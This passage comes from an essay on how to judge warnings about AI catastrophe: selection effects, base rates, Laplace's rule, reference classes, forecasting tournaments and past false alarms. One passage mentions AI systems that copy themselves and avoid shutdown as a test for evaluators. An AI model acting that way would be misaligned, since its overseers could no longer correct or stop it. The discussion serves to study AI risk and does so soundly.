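Ideas that resemble science fiction can seem less likely to be sound than dull ones because of how ideas reach people. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 ideas about the future are sound, and that a fifth of the sound ideas and a fifth of the unsound ones would make a good film. Suppose also that people hear about every sound idea and every filmable one, but only 5% of those that are both dull and unsound, since hardly anybody passes those on. Then 69% of the dull ideas people hear about are sound, compared with only 10% of the filmable ones. People who notice this difference are right, but 10% is also the share of sound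 ideas in the original thousand. Filmable ideas are therefore no worse than average, and the dull ones look better only because people never hear about most of the bad ones.

The second premise, that the warning sounds strange, depends partly on who is listening. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a columnist writes of being "perpetually astonished by smart people who believe things I find preposterous". The examples given are Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines and a geneticist's belief that Jesus rose from the dead, which have little in common except that both astonish the columnist.

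Almost any danger can also be made to sound silly by caricaturing it. Cegłowski describes a robot that improves its own jokes over a weekend until everyone who hears it dies laughing. He admits that this is a caricature, meant to "vaccinate" his audience against the real argument. Two centuries ago, it would have been easy to mock the idea that invisible creatures on a surgeon's hands were killing his patients.

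### What checking can and cannot do

One version of the third premise is that checking is impossible, and the other is that it isn't worth the effort. Cegłowski takes the first view when he compares AI risk to string theory, a branch of physics that no available experiment can test. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* similarly argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on parables and offers no theory that data could refute. Mechanize is an AI company with a commercial interest in the answer, but its criticism could still be right.

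A reader of Krueger's list divides this objection in two. The first part is that good research needs feedback, which is hard to get about an event that can happen only once. The reader had avoided the field for years for that reason and still considers it a major problem. The second part is that people should trust only claims that someone has verified by observation. That rule can't help people who have to decide before the event, because no one can verify the claim until after they have decided.

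Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. They couldn't find out by trying it, so they calculated the margin of safety, found it large enough, and went ahead. Cegłowski, who tells this story himself, says they could trust their answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody understands minds that well, so checks on AI risk will be less decisive. But the physicists rejected the danger because of a calculation, not because it sounded strange.

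The premises of the AI argument are easier to check than the whole story, as the experiments on unintended aims showed. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) sets out the argument to list its gaps. The argument's first claim is that any AI system much more capable than people will probably pursue goals. Grace lists three reasons people give for this: systems that pursue goals are useful, training may produce them even when nobody intends it, and some theoretical arguments suggest that a system that pursues goals weakly will come to pursue them more strongly. The first reason is about what customers will pay for, the second is about training, and the third is partly mathematical, so each needs a different kind of check.

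The other version of the premise is about cost. Suppose that 1% of warnings are true, that a quick check passes 90% of true warnings and 10% of false ones, and that a second, more thorough check does equally well. Out of 10,000 warnings:

| | True warnings left | False warnings left | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After the first check | 90 | 990 | 8% |
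| After a second, independent check | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| After a second check that half the remaining false warnings pass | 81 | 495 | 14% |

If the quick check takes an hour per warning and the thorough one takes 100 hours, checking every warning thoroughly would take a million hours. Doing the quick check first reduces the total to 118,000. The two checks together wrongly reject 19 of the 100 true warnings, but if true warnings usually sound strange, rejecting everything that sounds strange would reject nearly all of them.

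The last row shows what happens when the checks are not independent. If a false warning passed the first check because of a plausible mistake, a second examiner who learned the subject from the same books may make the same mistake. Many of the people who assess arguments about AI know one another and have read the same few authors, so ten endorsements from that circle might be worth only two or three independent ones. Their critics have the same problem. Astral Codex Ten describes someone who is 99.9% sure that nothing will happen and becomes 99.999% sure after several experts agree. If the experts all used the same rule of thumb he did, he should have stayed at 99.9%.

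Checking whether an argument is good can be almost uninformative if its advocates selected it from many. Suppose the advocates of a false conclusion try out 20 arguments, each with an independent 10% chance of passing the check, and publicise one that passes. They have an 88% chance of finding one. Advocates of a true conclusion would almost certainly find one too, so a listener who initially gave the conclusion a 1% chance should raise that to only 1.1% after hearing a single good argument. Knowing how the other 19 arguments did would help far more. Paying capable sceptics to spend years on the opposing case would also help, since few will do it unpaid.

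A check's value as evidence also depends on who does it. If an expert accepts 90% of true warnings and 10% of false ones, her approval raises a 1% credence to about 8%. If a newcomer accepts 90% of true warnings and 85% of false ones, his approval leaves it at about 1%. Alexander was in the newcomer's position when he read Velikovsky. Two people can therefore read the same argument and rightly draw different conclusions.

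A first impression adds little after a competent examination. Shabby paint is indirect evidence that a used car has a bad engine, so it hardly matters once a good mechanic has taken the engine apart and found nothing wrong. If the mechanic is careless, or the seller chose her, the paint is still some evidence. The AI argument falls between these cases. Competent people have examined parts of it and still disagree about what they found, so an outsider may reasonably give the first impression a little weight. Someone who has studied the argument closely and still objects that it sounds like a film should be able to say which step is wrong.

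### Rejecting a conclusion without finding the mistake

Sometimes an argument's conclusion seems impossible to believe, even though nobody can say which step is wrong. The philosopher G. E. Moore answered arguments against the existence of an external world by holding up his hands. He was surer that he had hands than of any premise in those arguments, so he concluded that one of the premises must be false. David Lewis later used the term "Moorean fact" for something people know better than the premises of any philosophical argument against it. Kelly (2005), in *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*, asks when people are justified in resisting an argument in which they can find no flaw, and when they are just being dogmatic.

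Most people sometimes decline to fully accept an argument they can't answer. Alexander says in a Slate Star Codex essay that he has never heard a coherent answer to the argument that people may be living in a simulation, but has never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly.

A person can consistently reject the conclusion of a valid argument if she doubts the premises enough. The argument's validity doesn't determine which premise she should doubt, and she may not know beforehand. If an argument has three premises and she has a credence of 90% in each, her doubts about them add up to 30 percentage points, so her credence in the conclusion must be at least 70%. If she wants to hold the conclusion at 1%, her doubts must add up to at least 99 points, so her credence in at least one premise must be 67% or lower.

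Philosophers disagree about how much Moore's reply establishes. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* attributes to Kelly the view that people should keep their judgments about particular cases when general principles conflict with them, and tries to undermine that view. Pickavance (2011) argues in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)* that Kelly's critique of scepticism fails.

Even if Moore's reply to the sceptic works for hands, it is much weaker against forecasts. Moore could see his hands, but nobody can see whether people will still be in charge in 2100. The main evidence that they will be is that they always have been, but in all that time nothing on Earth was more intelligent than they were. The warning about AI is that this may change, so the historical record can't refute it. Moore's reply works better against forecasts about next week. Someone who hears an apparently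 flawless argument that the world will end on Tuesday should probably not change her plans.

A long argument may deserve somewhat less confidence even if no one has found a mistake in it, because its terms may be vague, and a word such as "goal" may change its meaning slightly between steps. If each of six steps has an independent 5% chance of hiding a problem like that, the argument has about a 26% chance of failing somewhere. Lowering one's credence in the conclusion would be sensible, but the conclusion wouldn't be absurd, and it could still be true for some other reason.

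### When nobody looks

Alexander ends his essay on learned helplessness by conceding that somebody has to take strange ideas seriously, because only those people can discover that something basic is wrong. His later post in Astral Codex Ten illustrates what happens when nobody does. A night guard at a pillow shop checks every noise he hears and always finds that it was the wind, so he eventually starts ignoring the noises. He is right 99.9% of the time, but he no longer protects the shop.

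The same post describes an imaginary volcano with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. The honest experts sometimes worry about the colour of the lava. Their rivals secretly consult a rock carved with the words "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". A rival who serves for 30 years has a 97% chance of retiring with a perfect record, so the queen promotes the rivals and punishes the worriers. By the time the volcano erupts, only the rivals are left. Because the rock would have the same record, a good record of dismissing rare disasters is poor evidence of skill.

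This criticism applies to people responsible for investigating risks. A voter with a job and children can reasonably leave most strange warnings for others to check. But if regulators and AI researchers also leave them unchecked, the voter is relying on checks that nobody has made.

Experts may avoid investigating an unfamiliar risk because doing so can damage their reputations. The philosopher Huw Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, calls this a "reputation trap". His example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can release useful energy at around room temperature. Other laboratories failed to reproduce the original results in 1989, and the subject became disreputable. Price says that scientists now ignore new results because they regard cold fusion as pseudoscience, and regard it as pseudoscience because of those early failures. This reasoning is circular, but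 anyone who says so risks being seen as a crank too.

Price's experience also shows that examining a disreputable idea on its merits can mislead, as can relying on the reputation of the people behind a claim. In 2011 he and a physicist friend bet a dinner on which of two unlikely claims was more likely to be true. His friend chose a report of particles travelling faster than light, because respectable scientists had made it. Price chose a cold fusion reactor built by an engineer named Andrea Rossi, because he knew of no watertight argument that it was impossible. The particle result came from a badly connected optical cable. Rossi's reactor at first seemed to do well in tests, and in 2015 Price thought cold fusion was probably on its way to becoming mainstream. Then Rossi's backers refused to pay an $89 million fee, and the resulting court case weakened confidence in his claims. Price also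 went to a demonstration in Stockholm, which didn't impress him.

Price still thinks such ideas deserve more attention, because wasting some time and money on a dead end is a small loss compared with wrongly dismissing a new source of energy or a real catastrophe. That is a fair reason to look at Rossi's evidence, but it doesn't help anyone interpret it correctly. Price also admits that he isn't sure how to remove harmful reputation traps without letting in many bad ideas.

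His own attempt was the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which he helped to found. When he remarked in 2012 that some of its subjects seemed "a bit flakey", the astronomer Martin Rees replied that this was why the project mattered. The founders hoped to use Cambridge's reputation to make the subjects respectable enough for people to find out which risks deserved attention.

Reputation traps also make experts' silence about a danger harder for outsiders to interpret, because it may not mean that the experts have looked and found nothing. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a New Scientist article, an AI researcher describes first assuming that it did, then deciding after ten years in the field that the real reasons were mainly cultural and historical. Earlier waves of excitement had come to nothing, so by 2012 most researchers had turned to narrow tasks and stopped asking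 what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence.

Suppose an expert who knew of a real danger would mention it only 20% of the time. Her silence should then lower an outsider's credence in the danger only from 5% to 4%. Now that many AI researchers talk about extinction, the pressure may sometimes work the other way, and someone who doubts the danger may keep quiet in a laboratory where everyone else is worried. Outsiders would then have to be equally careful about inferring danger from a lack of objections.

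## Estimating a risk that has no precedent

AI has never permanently escaped human control, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the risk. The obvious starting point is that people have worked on AI for about 70 years without a catastrophe.

### What a clean record rules out

Pierre-Simon Laplace, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, found a formula for cases like this. Suppose an event has the same probability every year, and nobody has any idea beforehand what that probability is. If the event has happened $s$ times in $n$ years, the chance that it will happen next year is

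$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

After 70 years without a catastrophe, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of one in the next year at 1/72, or about 1.4%. Laplace started by treating every annual probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each year without a catastrophe then makes the higher probabilities less likely.

Statisticians also use a shortcut called the rule of three, which gives an upper limit instead of a best guess. If the annual probability is $p$, the chance of $n$ quiet years in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$:

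$$(1-p)^{70}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{70}\approx 4\%$$

So even if conditions had stayed the same, the record would rule out only an annual risk above about 4%, with 95% confidence. That isn't very reassuring, since a 4% annual risk compounds to 87% over 50 years. The calculation gives no reason to believe the risk is that high, but 70 years is too short to rule it out. Ruling out an annual risk above 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without an occurrence.

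Laplace's figure also depends heavily on his starting assumption. A common alternative, which gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1, halves the figure to 0.7%.

The bigger problem is that conditions have changed. No insurer would give a seventeen-year-old who passed her driving test last week a discount for 17 years without an accident, because she wasn't driving for most of that time. For most of the past 70 years, AI meant programs that played draughts or read postcodes, and none of them could have taken over anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that the systems of late 2025 couldn't have done so either. If that is right, none of the 70 years was a real test, so $n=0$ and Laplace's formula gives 1/2, the same as his starting assumption.

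Or suppose the risk existed all along but doubled every five years as AI improved. The early decades then hardly matter, and the record rules out only a present risk above about one in three per year. The risk could also fall if safety research gets ahead of the technology, and the old record doesn't help predict that either.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. It could use everyone in the same city, or only people of the same age with the same type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in AI as Normal Technology that this choice might change the estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a comparison is harder for Greece leaving the euro, which many people feared in 2015. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, says one could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from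 an international agreement or a forced change of currency. This is the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and somebody has to decide which one to use.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander gets opposite base rates from two reference classes. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of farming has killed everyone, so the base rate for inventions is about 0%. But he says that about a dozen times, one of our ancestral species gave rise to a more intelligent one that wiped it out, which puts the base rate for smarter successors at about 100%. Fossils weaken the second claim, because they suggest that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus*, one of his pairs, lived at the same time for hundreds of thousands of years. Contributors to LessWrong call this kind of argument "reference class tennis" and recommend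 avoiding it.

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by Freitas-Groff, estimates the risk from classes of events to which the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) might belong. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. Depending on how he combined the classes, the chance that superhuman AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He offers these figures as priors, which people should then adjust in light of specific arguments about AI.

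| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff measured | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more intelligent species | Share of other species that died out | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing everyone | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
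| Other proposed causes of extinction | Chance of human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest, and most of that spread comes from what people compare AI to. Someone who groups it with other things that might kill everyone, such as asteroids and exploding stars, gets a tiny estimate. Someone who compares it to a cleverer species gets a large one, because many large animals died out soon after people arrived. Freitas-Groff gives reasons to doubt both comparisons. Asteroids have no aims, so AI could well be more dangerous, but the case for the danger from AI is also more speculative. AI also might not drive people out the way one animal species drives out another.

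The method of averaging also affects the result. The ordinary average of 0.01% and 10% is about 5%, but their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is only about 0.3%. For the class of intelligent species, switching from the ordinary average to the geometric mean lowers the result from 6.7% to 0.5%.

Superhuman AI would be an invention, so earlier inventions may seem the most natural class to compare it with. No invention has caused human extinction, so estimates from this class depend heavily on the starting assumption. Freitas-Groff used the assumption that turns Laplace's 1.4% into 0.7%. His lowest figure, 0.61%, is the result after 81 inventions without an extinction, and his highest, 6.33%, is close to the result after seven. He did the calculation both for single inventions and for categories of inventions. Grouping inventions into categories leaves fewer cases without an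 extinction, which raises the estimated risk for the next case even though the history is the same.

He also estimated that superhuman AGI would end up controlling between 5% and 60% of humanity's resources. He expects total existential risk, which includes people permanently losing power, to fall between that range and his range for extinction.

Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and asks people not to treat it as definitive, but it is still useful for checking other people's estimates. Anyone who puts the risk at one in a million needs a reason to think AI is safer than asteroids and the other proposed causes, because that credence is below even their average. A credence of 50% is far above the average for every class, so it relies on specific arguments about AI. He also thinks his priors are high enough that the worry doesn't depend on reasoning like Pascal's wager, in which an enormous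 stake makes up for a tiny probability.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on any such figure. In their 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. Someone who publishes odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, but a government that stops companies from releasing their AI models openly has to justify the decision to the people who lose by it. It can't do that with a number that the forecaster can't explain.

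Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is induction from similar past cases. They think the cases proposed for AI are all too remote, because nobody can learn from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them.

Another method is deductive, and starts from a model of how things work. In one story, Sherlock Holmes says before a stakeout that his chance of catching a suspect is exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is looking for a jewel in one of six busts of Napoleon and the rest of the man's behaviour is predictable. Astronomers can model asteroids well enough to make similar estimates. AI forecasters have tried assuming that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is much weaker than any in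 the asteroid model, and it has no bearing on whether people would stay in control.

The last way is subjective and relies on a forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think this merely excuses the forecaster from showing any reasoning. The forecaster instead asks people to trust a track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could justify that trust for events as rare as extinction.

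Their argument uses two imaginary forecasters who answer many questions about different events. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. The first always reports the true probability. The second does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one in a million chance. She is clearly worse, but their forecasts differ on only about one question in a hundred, and the effect on her score is very small. Under the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, they would have to answer about a hundred million questions before there was a 95% chance that the first forecaster had the better score. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, they would have to answer about a trillion.

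The calculation goes like this. Call the second forecaster's minimum $\varepsilon$, here 0.01. Her minimum affects a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions and costs her about $\varepsilon$ on each under the logarithmic score, so her average score is worse by about $\varepsilon^2$. Luck makes individual scores vary, with a variance of about 0.1. After $N$ questions, the effect of luck on the average is about $\sqrt{0.1/N}$, and this has to be much smaller than $\varepsilon^2$ before anyone can see the difference:

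$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{N}}\ll\varepsilon^2\quad\Rightarrow\quad N\sim\frac{1}{\varepsilon^4}=10^8$$

Under the Brier score the difference is about $\varepsilon^3$, so $N$ grows to about $1/\varepsilon^6$.

These huge numbers come largely from having the forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both equally wherever they agreed, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. Asking only about rare events would take even fewer. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, and another gives each a one in a million chance. If the first forecaster is right, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the events will happen. If none does, the first forecaster has probably been exaggerating. So Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the problem when they say that nobody could detect this kind of error. The main obstacle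 is again the reference class problem, because nobody has 300 events that resemble extinction by AI, and a good record on rare bankruptcies might not carry over.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. And a forecaster who can't decide between several figures gets the best expected score by reporting their average. If she thinks that 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be right, she should report about 3.4%, although her middle guess is only 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle guess may be closer to what she really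 believes, but the average is still the right figure for calculating expected harm. They set aside the reasons why estimates might be too low, because they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to giving probabilities to one-off events, and such probabilities can be useful. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at about 70% by 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. Those figures were more helpful than saying that war was possible. But forecasters could draw on many past wars, and the outcome was soon known. The example therefore supports forecasting unusual events in general more strongly than it supports any particular figure about AI.

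A reader who commented on the 2024 essay gave a more serious reply. The reader argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small, or that Narayanan and Kapoor are right to claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. The reader agreed with their advice to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, but suggested that those policies should also do some good if the risk is high, which seems right.

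Another reader pointed out that the size of a risk depends on what people do about it, a problem that better data wouldn't fix. An asteroid is less likely to hit the Earth if people try to push it off course than if they do nothing. With AI it is hard to say what doing nothing would mean, because companies need to make their systems do as they are told in order to sell them. A minister deciding whether to pay for safety work needs to know whether a forecast of 5% is the risk after decades of that work or the risk without it.

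### Whether ignorance favours safety

Tyler Cowen, who had described the "growthers" and "base-raters" of the early pandemic, went further than Narayanan and Kapoor. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argues that nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea of what it would bring, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He thinks people who argue about destruction for long enough talk themselves into gloom, because it is much easier to describe than a future in which things work out. He recommends "radical agnosticism", in which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", and concludes that people should "take the plunge".

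Alexander calls it the safe uncertainty fallacy to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, nobody would have any idea what was going to happen, but that would hardly be a reason to relax. Alexander considers three ways to improve Cowen's argument. First, extinction may have a very low base rate, but then somebody has to say which base rate applies to AI, or to starships. Second, extinction may be only one of a hundred possible outcomes, and so have a 1% chance, but anyone could push that number lower by inventing more scenarios, such as the aliens wanting to trade or to study people. Third, perhaps people should treat a danger as zero until somebody proves it. Against this, Alexander recalls that doctors dismissed the worry that the new coronavirus could spread between people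 because there was no evidence for it, when nobody had yet studied the question.

The overall risk is the chance that at least one bad scenario happens, which can be high even though, as Cowen rightly says, each specific scenario is unlikely. If a house has 30 ways in, and each has an independent 1% chance of letting in a burglar this year, the house has a 26% chance of being burgled.

Alexander's summary is a bit unfair, though, because Cowen never says that everything will be fine. He supports work on making AI do what people intend and has helped fund some of it. His case for going ahead also relies on the claims that the long period of stability Americans are used to is ending anyway, that AI can help with other existential risks, and that waiting could let China take the lead. These may be good reasons, but they are forecasts, and so is his view that the good from AI will considerably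 outweigh the bad. If nobody can predict the effects of a radical technology, he can't put much weight on his own forecasts either.

At the end of *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander says that people who are totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, but this rule doesn't always work. It works for his example, whether bloxors are greeblic, because nobody knows what the words mean and there is no more reason to expect a yes than a no. But if a bag contains one ball of a single unknown colour, the rule gives a 50% chance each that the ball is red, blue or green. These add up to 150%, which is impossible.

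The rule works only when there are exactly two possibilities and no reason to favour either. "AI kills everyone", "AI takes control but leaves people alive" and "people stay in control" can't all have a 50% chance. Alexander's rule has the same flaw he found in the argument about a hundred outcomes. It treats the items on a list as equally likely, even though somebody could have drawn up the list differently.

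People aren't totally ignorant about AI. Alexander himself reached a figure of 33% for extinction by thinking about the question for years. He is right that a low figure needs reasons, but a figure of 50% needs them too. Someone who has no good reason for any single figure can give a range or decline to give an estimate.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament to find out whether people who disagreed about extinction could change one another's minds. It ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or other threats to humanity, and the others were "superforecasters", who had unusually good records of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the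 institute, describes four stages in which participants made forecasts and discussed them. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for a long time, so the institute paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and also predicted other participants' forecasts well.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Each group also disagreed a lot internally. *AI as Normal Technology* reports that a quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less, while three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that the middle 90% of answers from both groups together, with seven people left out, ran from about one in a million to 37%.

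Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the subject.

Both medians warrant caution. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. Roughly half of the experts dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusual. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that their estimates partly reflect how dangerous they think the world is in general.

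The wording of a question can also change people's estimates greatly. In a separate survey of the public, people who gave their answers as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought this would have affected the tournament's participants less, since the experts mostly had views already and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could change an estimate from 3% to 0.3%.

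### Why the two sides disagree

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, written discussion and video calls (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%.

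The obvious explanations for the disagreement didn't fit. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. They also broadly agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%.

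The two groups disagreed about what would happen next, and how fast. The worried group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, the sceptics by about 2450. But they gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, of AI doing severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, including harms short of extinction. The sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Each side had its own reference class, and eight weeks of argument did little to change either side's choice.

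The worried side was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. One commenter on the study suggested that they had to rely on such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it would happen, while a sceptic can point to the past. Another commenter agreed but thought this didn't help the worried side's case, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

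Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and the worried group would become less so if there were none by 2030. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

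### What accurate forecasts of AI progress can show

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. On average across four measures of that progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance and the experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

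This is evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. Separately, the four results have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 4 in the experts' favour. Multiplying the ratios would give 65, but the results aren't independent, since one general speeding-up of AI would explain all four.

Another possibility is that experts expect too much progress in their own fields, and the AI experts happened to work in a fast-moving one. The climate questions fit that explanation. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Across all the short-term questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between people's accuracy on those questions and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was.

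By 2026 superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, if AGI arrives this century, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The definition is demanding, since AGI has to beat nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Both groups may still underestimate how fast AI is improving. In April and May they forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The medians were about three and a half hours, but before the survey closed, METR had already reported three hours and six minutes for an early version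 of Anthropic's Mythos model.

A survey in May and June asked about catastrophes in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's chance that AI would directly cause one:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
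| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These experts' figures imply a risk that changes over time. In the rapid case, it is about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about half that afterwards. Both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt.

The same survey also covered much smaller disasters, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Such disasters would give forecasters events to count, as small impacts do for asteroids. Some participants also expected them to prompt protective rules before anything worse happened.

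Forecasts of capabilities test only part of the argument for catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe from powerful AI is the chance that people build it, multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. In the 2023 study, both the worried and the sceptics put the chance that people build it at about 90%. Dividing each side's final estimate by that figure gives a rough chance that powerful AI, once built, causes a catastrophe, which is about 23% for the worried and 0.13% for the sceptics. They disagree almost entirely about what powerful AI would do, and a maths benchmark is a poor test of that.

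Being wrong about the speed of progress should still change a sceptic's estimate somewhat. Suppose that in 2022 she gave rapid progress a 20% chance, and thought the risk of extinction was 1% if progress was rapid and 0.2% if it was slow. Her overall estimate was then 0.36%, close to the median superforecaster's. If the results since then persuade her that rapid progress has a 60% chance, her estimate rises to 0.68%. Even if she becomes certain of rapid progress, it reaches only 1%. To reach the AI experts' 3%, she would also have to believe that powerful AI would be more dangerous than she had thought. The sceptics in the 2023 study said that real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways, and the development of more lethal technologies, might persuade them of that.

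## How earlier warnings about new hazards turned out

In the dispute over AI risk, worried people cite asbestos, sceptics cite the millennium bug, and either side could list many similar cases. Knowing how often warnings about new hazards turn out to be true would help more, but few researchers have tried to count.

### How many warnings were false alarms

The best-known collection of cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which looks for the first credible warning about each of 14 hazards. Reports of radiation injuries began in 1896, a clear warning about asbestos came in 1898, and one about CFCs (gases then common in fridges and spray cans) came in 1974. In all 14 cases the authorities failed to act on an early warning.

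The editors also looked for the opposite mistake, precautions that had proved unnecessary. They invited industry representatives to submit examples, but no suitable ones emerged. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions two candidates for later study, the dumping of sewage sludge in the North Sea and the millennium bug.

A book that covers only missed hazards cannot show how common false alarms are. The European Environment Agency acknowledged this gap in its second volume (2013) and included a chapter to fill it. For that chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and compiled 88 cases that someone had called false alarms. They checked each case against scientific reviews. A case counted as a real false alarm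 only if a regulator had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk didn't exist.

Only four cases passed:

- a decision in 1971 to plant extra maize in the United States, because officials wrongly expected a crop disease to return
- the American programme to vaccinate everybody against swine flu in 1976
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which the United States required from 1977
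- the reluctance of the US Food and Drug Administration to allow food irradiation, which kills germs.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled.

A strict test confirmed four of the 88 alleged false alarms, or 4.5%, and Hansen and Tickner call the fear of false alarms "misplaced". Because most of the cases came from a handful of works about scares and over-regulation, 4.5% is not the share of all warnings that are false. To find that share, someone would have to list every warning that regulators acted on, including the ones nobody complained about, and work out how many were wrong.

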